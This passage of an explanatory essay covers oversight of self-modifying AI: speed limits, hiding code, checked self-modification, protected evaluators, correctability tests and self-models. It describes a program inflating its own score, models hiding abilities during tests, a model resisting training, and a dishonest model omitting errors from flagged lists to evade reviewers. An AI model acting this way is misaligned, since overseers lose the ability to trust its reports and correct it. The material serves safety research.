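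Anthropic plans to limit how often the cycle of improvement can repeat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow. If the 14-day delay applies to every model, there can be at most 26 generations a year. The delay would lengthen a 90-day cycle by only 16% but triple a 7-day one.

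A delay at one company doesn't slow its competitors. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants all AI companies, including itself, to plan how they would slow down together if AI models started to create the next generation of models. OpenAI also supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

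### Hiding the code

Developers can keep a system from obtaining its own code by denying it access to the files. The recursion theorem doesn't undo this, because it doesn't give an existing program a way to obtain its code.

The theorem does matter if the system can write other programs. Suppose an agent can't read its own source but can write and run a new agent. Because it wrote the new agent's source, it can include a copy of that source in the new agent, using the same method as self-printing programs. The new agent then has a self-description, although the first agent never had one. To prevent this, developers would have to restrict which programs the agent can write or run.

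This applies directly to the scaffolds of AI agents, which are ordinary text that a language model can read and write, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the model's weights. A model computes with its weights but doesn't receive them as input, so it can't work them out by reasoning. To output its own weights, a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each would have to produce 200 gigabytes of numbers. The recursion theorem concerns programs in general and doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size has room for a description of its own weights.

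A model with access to the file that stores its weights could read them, so the protection comes from file permissions rather than from any limit on the model's intelligence. The weights of open-weight models can't be hidden because anyone can download them.

Even when concealment works and a system has no access to its own description, it can still learn how it behaves by observing its outputs. Developers can also still inspect the system with tools such as mirrors.

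### Restricting the changes

Developers could instead let a system propose any change, then check whether each one is safe before allowing it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer about a program's behaviour. A checker can avoid approving unsafe changes by rejecting everything it can't verify, but it will then reject some safe changes. It is easier to allow only kinds of change that are simple to check.

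For example, the sorting program could be allowed to change only its cutoff, and only to a whole number from 50 to 200. The checker then has to read only one number. Every permitted version sorts correctly, and by the earlier formulas, none takes more than about 1.8 times as many steps as the faster method on lists of 50 items or more. But the restriction can exclude the best cutoff. The best cutoff was 108 for a program that checks the length once, but for one that checks again after each split it was 32, which is below the permitted range.

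Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study a restriction of this kind for systems that learn from examples. (A different group developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) They limit a system's capacity to fit different patterns, measured as the largest number of examples for which the system has a rule to match each possible combination of yes and no answers.

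Suppose that every available rule has the form "yes if the number is greater than k". These rules can give either answer for the number 3, but none of them gives yes for 3 and no for 7. The same limit applies to any two numbers, so the capacity is 1. A system with a capacity of 1,000 can fit 1,000 suitably chosen examples perfectly even if coin tosses determined the answers, in which case its perfect score wouldn't show how well it would do on new examples.

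Wang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of self-modification:

| Kind of change | What the system changes | Effect on its ability to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns, such as the size of its training steps | Can't make up for unlimited capacity |
| Representational | Which rules it can express | Safe only if capacity stays below a fixed limit |
| Architectural | The layout of its parts, such as the depth of a network | Matters through the rules that the layout can express |
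| Substrate | The kind of machine it runs on | None if the machines can simulate each other, but a machine with fixed memory may be unable to learn |
| Metacognitive | How it chooses and approves changes | Can preserve learning by rejecting changes that exceed the limit |

Their main theorem concerns a standard guarantee of learning, which is that a system given enough examples will probably come close to the best rule it can express, whatever the source of the examples. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the versions that its way of choosing changes could produce.

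A system with more capacity needs more examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the difference between a rule's measured error rate and its true one can be as large as √(capacity/number of examples). With 1,000 examples, that is 10 percentage points for a capacity of 10, but 100 points for a capacity of 1,000, which guarantees nothing. If capacity can grow without limit, no number of examples is enough for every version of the system.

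The "tension" in the title arises because a change that raises a system's score today can also raise its capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that some systems will keep making such changes until they lose the guarantee, but the proof assumes that the system's measure of success rewards capacity itself. Without that assumption, a system free to increase its capacity may or may not lose the guarantee.

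### Two tests for each change

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the new version stays within a capacity limit and its error rate on separate validation examples is at least 2ε + τ lower than the current version's. Here ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.

Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point. The measured error rate must then fall by at least 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. The old version's true error rate could be as low as 18% and the new version's as high as 17%, so the real improvement is at least 1 point. If no rule within the capacity limit has an error rate below 10%, the system can accept at most ten changes.

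In one experiment, a system learned from 150 examples and could keep switching to more flexible curves. When it accepted every curve that fitted the training examples at least as well as the previous one, its final error rate on new examples was 40.9%. With the two tests, the error rate was 35.0%, which is close to the best possible because the experiment reversed 35% of the labels at random.

The experiment doesn't show that the capacity limit caused the improvement, because the system that did worse lacked both the limit and the validation test. The limit may never have rejected anything. It was 31, and the most flexible curves had degree 30, which for curves in one variable means a capacity of exactly 31. A second experiment limited the total size of the training steps, which kept the gap between training and test performance smaller. Both experiments used small artificial datasets, and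 neither covered architectural, substrate or metacognitive changes.

One objection is that large neural networks often do well on new examples even when their capacity far exceeds the number of training examples. Wang and colleagues reply that one such network may do well, but that risk builds up when a system expands itself hundreds of times. Their small experiments give this limited support. The theorem covers every possible source of examples, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the examples it receives. The guarantee also does not ensure safety, because a system can pass both tests while getting better at something harmful.

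### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

These tests are useful only if the system can't change them. Suppose the sorting program scores each version as m divided by the number of steps, with m set to 1, and its random changes can affect m as well as the cutoff. A change that raises m to 100 makes the score 100 times as high, so the program keeps the change even though it sorts no faster. This can happen without a self-model or any intention to cheat.

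*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) therefore argues that the tests must be part of a protected layer, such as a separate monitor, an outside approval system or a restriction built into the hardware. Lu's learning agent had a protected check of this kind, and the main Hyperagents experiments kept evaluation and parent selection fixed.

They also propose testing whether a system still responds to correction. Suppose a correction initially changes a system's estimate by 10 points, but after several self-modifications the same correction changes it by only 1 point. The system may do its usual tasks as well as before, so ordinary tests would miss the problem. The proposed test gives each new version the same set of corrections, measures how much its behaviour changes on related cases, and rejects versions that respond too little.

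The evidence that this happens is weak so far. In a small experiment, corrections raised accuracy on related examples by 0.50 percentage points in a system with limited training and by 0.44 points in one trained for longer. The difference between these gains was much smaller than the variation between runs.

A fixed evaluator could also limit how much a system improves. If the tests cover only sorting speed, a version that uses less memory scores no higher. This may be one reason the hyperagents stopped improving.

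But an evaluator that a system can't alter can still change over time. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the capacity limit grow in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples the limit might be 100. With a million it would be 1,000, and the possible measurement error, by the rough formula above, would still fall from 10 points to about 3. People can also add new tests between rounds. This slows improvement but doesn't permanently limit it.

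Wang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a system correctable may reduce its performance, and compare this to a driver who leaves enough distance to brake. They argue that the loss is worth accepting when mistakes could be serious.

People can also decide whether the process should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. The outside evaluator has to keep up with the system, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge during development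 itself.

### Should developers build self-models in?

Yang argues that agents should keep reliable records of their abilities and permissions, because they could then assign tasks better and recover from failures. OpenAI reported a related aim in August 2026: it is training its most capable models to be more honest about their "actions, capabilities, and limitations". To report its limitations accurately, a model needs some information about them.

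Accurate reports would make oversight more efficient. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will find about 5 errors. If the model marks 100 answers as doubtful and 40 of those are wrong, reviewers can find 40 errors by checking those.

A self-model can also protect a system from damaging itself. Everitt and colleagues studied a realistic agent, which judges changes to itself by its current goal. This agent keeps its goal even if its designers add no penalty for self-modification, but it would also keep a mistaken goal.

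The case against self-models is that a system could use them to get around oversight. Bozoukov and colleagues warn that models able to describe their own behaviour may be better at hiding their abilities during tests. Højmark and Newman worry that a model that understands its own training could prevent that training from changing its bad goals. Lindsey writes that introspection could make a model's explanations more reliable but could also help it deceive people.

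In the example of the 1,000 answers, a dishonest model could leave certain errors out of its list of doubtful answers. Reviewers who checked only that list would miss those errors, so they would also have to check a random sample of the other answers. A better self-model makes an honest model's list more useful, but it also helps a dishonest model choose which errors to leave out.

Developers can't avoid this problem by not building self-models in, because language models already acquire some ability to predict and describe their own behaviour. But developers have some choice about which kinds of self-knowledge to encourage. A model's estimate that it gets 75% of a certain type of task right is useful to reviewers and tells the model little about how they check its work. Detailed information about the checks would improve the model's reports less and make it easier for the model to avoid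 detection.

Developers can also keep the estimates in records that the model can't edit, as Yang proposes, so that reviewers can compare them with test results. To test whether these records improve oversight, researchers could give some reviewers the model's answers and estimates and others only the answers, then compare how many errors each group finds. They would need to include models trained to conceal some of their errors, since an experiment using only honest models would show only the benefits of the records.
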